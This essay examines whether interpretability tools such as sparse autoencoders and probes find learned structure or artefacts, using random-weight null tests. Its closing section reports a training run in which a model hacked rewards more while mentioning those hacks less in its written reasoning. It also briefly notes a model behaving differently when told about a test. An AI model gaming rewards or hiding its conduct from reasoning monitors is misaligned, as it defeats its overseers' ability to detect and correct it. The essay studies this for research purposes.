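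A sparse autoencoder searches for concepts that nobody has chosen in advance. Researchers suspect that a network stores more concepts than it has numbers in a layer, by giving each concept a direction, a particular pattern across all the numbers. The autoencoder tries to take the mixture apart:

activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, and each z measures how strongly that direction is present. Training pushes nearly all the z values to zero, so that a few directions account for each input. In one typical case, an autoencoder learned 73,728 directions, known as features, for a layer with 2,304 numbers. Nobody can examine so many by hand, so a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most and writes a description of it. Researchers then score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict which other passages activate the feature.

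### A network that has learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can serve as the dead salmon for all three tools. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which collects such findings, reports that saliency maps can still look plausible after researchers randomise a model's weights. A map that mostly traces the outlines of objects would look sensible whatever the model had learned.

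The paper adds an example with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. For every layer, they calculated the main patterns of variation in the activations and tested whether each pattern was correlated with the labels. Several correlations were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and they expected that doing so would remove these correlations, as it had for the salmon.

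A probe also predicted the labels from the random network's activations, and this result is harder to dismiss. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn to tell "wonderful" from "terrible". The activations do contain this information, but it comes from the sentence, not from anything BERT has learned. Crediting BERT with it would be similar to the mistake of the polywater chemists, who recorded a real spectrum and attributed it to water.

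### Features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the same kind of null test on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. They then scored descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models.

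As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell to near chance. The scoring procedure could therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but it could not reliably be used to determine whether structure came from training.

Features in random networks usually responded to one word or a few, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. In the untrained 6.9-billion-weight model, one feature responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, training machines or running shoes, but the language model's description began "Nouns denoting people who train others". An average score hides the difference between random and trained networks because a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe.

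Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a different null test, in which they kept the language model trained but made part of the autoencoder random. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of their descriptions, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a single feature had to pick out a concept such as sentiment. When the task was to edit one fact in the model's answers without changing related ones, such as the country Paris is in but not the language spoken there, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

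This is less damaging than it sounds, because the closest matches came mainly from autoencoders that were only partly random. Their directions had to stay near random starting points, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful one, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have about 0.02, so these autoencoders could still learn a lot. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. But the score for picking out a concept hardly changed, so that test is weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned anything.

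Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on a known signal, as Weber's critics had tested their gravitational-wave detectors. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore copy activations fairly well without finding most of the features they were made from.

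### Comparing a model with its random twins

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making such comparisons routine. Researchers apply the same tool to the trained network and to many copies with random weights, then calculate:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If none of the 100 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven match it, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which most researchers would not count as significant.

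The researchers tried this on three probes. With 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. When the probe had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The third probe used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained model's initial word representations, which accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the last layer.

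A trained model that fails the test may still contain the information. The trained and untrained BERT receive the same words, and the probe may have been too crude to detect what training added. In the later layers, the trained BERT began to outperform the untrained one on sentiment.

Passing is, in the paper's words, "a low bar". It shows that training changed the score, but not that the researcher's explanation of the change is right. For example, a network may carry a word's part of speech through its layers without ever using it, and a probe would still find it. What the test measures also depends on how much of the copy is random. A copy that keeps the trained word representations tests what the later layers add, while a completely random one tests the whole network.

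### When several explanations fit

A more serious problem is that two incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network. Its input is 0 or 1, two parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. The output therefore always equals the input.

Suppose a researcher switches off one part at a time to find out which ones produce this behaviour. The network still works without B, so A seems to explain everything, but it also works without A, so B seems to explain everything too. The table shows whether each explanation predicts the right output.

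| Explanation | Normal use | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | Yes | Yes | Not when the input is 0 |
| Only B matters | Yes | Not when the input is 0 | Yes |
| Both matter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nothing distinguishes the three explanations in normal use. A preference for simplicity makes the problem worse, because it favours the two that leave something out. Forcing each part to 1 does distinguish them, but only because the researcher already knows where to intervene.

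Large networks also have backup routes of this kind. Researchers have switched off components that seemed important and found that others compensated, which they call the hydra effect. Removing the prism was informative in Blondlot's laboratory because only the prism was supposed to bend the rays. But if a network's output stays the same after a part is removed, the part may do nothing or it may have a substitute.

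Exhaustive studies of very small networks have found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even when the networks had random weights. A more careful statistical test does not solve this problem. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart.

### In defence of the tools

The people who ran these null tests do not think the tools are useless. Heap and colleagues stress that autoencoders may still find learned concepts in trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not the method itself. The structure an autoencoder finds in a random network may even be real, because language is full of individually rare words and a random network preserves some of that pattern. The mistake would then be to say that the network had learned this structure.

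There is also direct evidence that trained models contain more structure for the tools to find than random ones do. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which description scores clearly separated trained single-layer networks from random ones, and another in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from chess models after training. Friedman and Duede describe experiments in which researchers changed a model's activations along a supposed "truth direction" and so changed whether it treated a statement as true. Such an intervention is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the activations affect what the model does.

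Some defenders judge a tool by whether it is useful, for instance in catching a medical model that relies on scanner marks. This standard is reasonable, but a test of usefulness also needs to compare the tool's explanations with random ones, which might be just as useful.

People who study AI models have a great advantage over neuroscientists because they can read every activation, change any part of the network and rerun it as often as they like. They can also make a hundred random copies of it for comparison, whereas Bennett used a single fish.

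### Do the readings need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede doubt that looking inside a model can, by itself, show whether it has beliefs, desires or intentions. They are concerned partly because a probe learns whatever separates the labels. In a set of ordinary facts, the true statements are also the ones that experts widely believe, so a probe for truth may instead be detecting expert opinion. They mention one truth probe, trained on affirmative sentences, that failed on sentences containing "not".

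The main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Either state can lead to the same words, so a probe that finds "innocent" in a model's activations cannot show whether the model believes it or only accepts it. Philosophers distinguish the two by what happens when circumstances change. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one setting to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake.

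Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start by testing behaviour. Researchers would vary the evidence, the stakes and the setting, see what the model does, and use internal tools alongside these tests. This would have helped with the truth probes, since a wider range of sentences exposed the probe that failed on negation.

Behaviour has the opposite weakness, however, because very different internal processes can produce the same outputs. No number of ordinary questions would reveal which parts the network with parts A and B used. A model may also behave differently when it is told what a test is about, as GPT-5.1 did when researchers told it that an image was missing. Combining behavioural tests with inspection of a model's internals is more promising than using either alone, if each can catch errors the other would miss.

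### A reading that training changed

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read it to find out what a model is doing, which requires no special tool. But training can change what the model writes without changing what it does.

Google found an example while looking into reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally also affecting the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

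| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The penalty mostly changed what the model wrote about its cheating. Its solutions showed more signs of cheating than before, although anyone who saw only the first figure would think that the penalty had worked.

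A rough calculation shows how misleading the 61 per cent drop is. If hacks rose as much as the signs of hacking did, every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 at the end. The number the model left unmentioned would rise from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61 per cent drop would come from the model writing less about its hacks rather than committing fewer.

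For comparison, Google also had a similar run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty, and the model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate throughout. This makes the penalty the likely cause, although two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in other models.

Google could discover the problem only because it had the solutions themselves to check against the model's account of them. Even the 36.4 per cent includes only hacks that someone could recognise in a solution. A hack that left no sign there and went unmentioned in the reasoning would be missing from all three figures.
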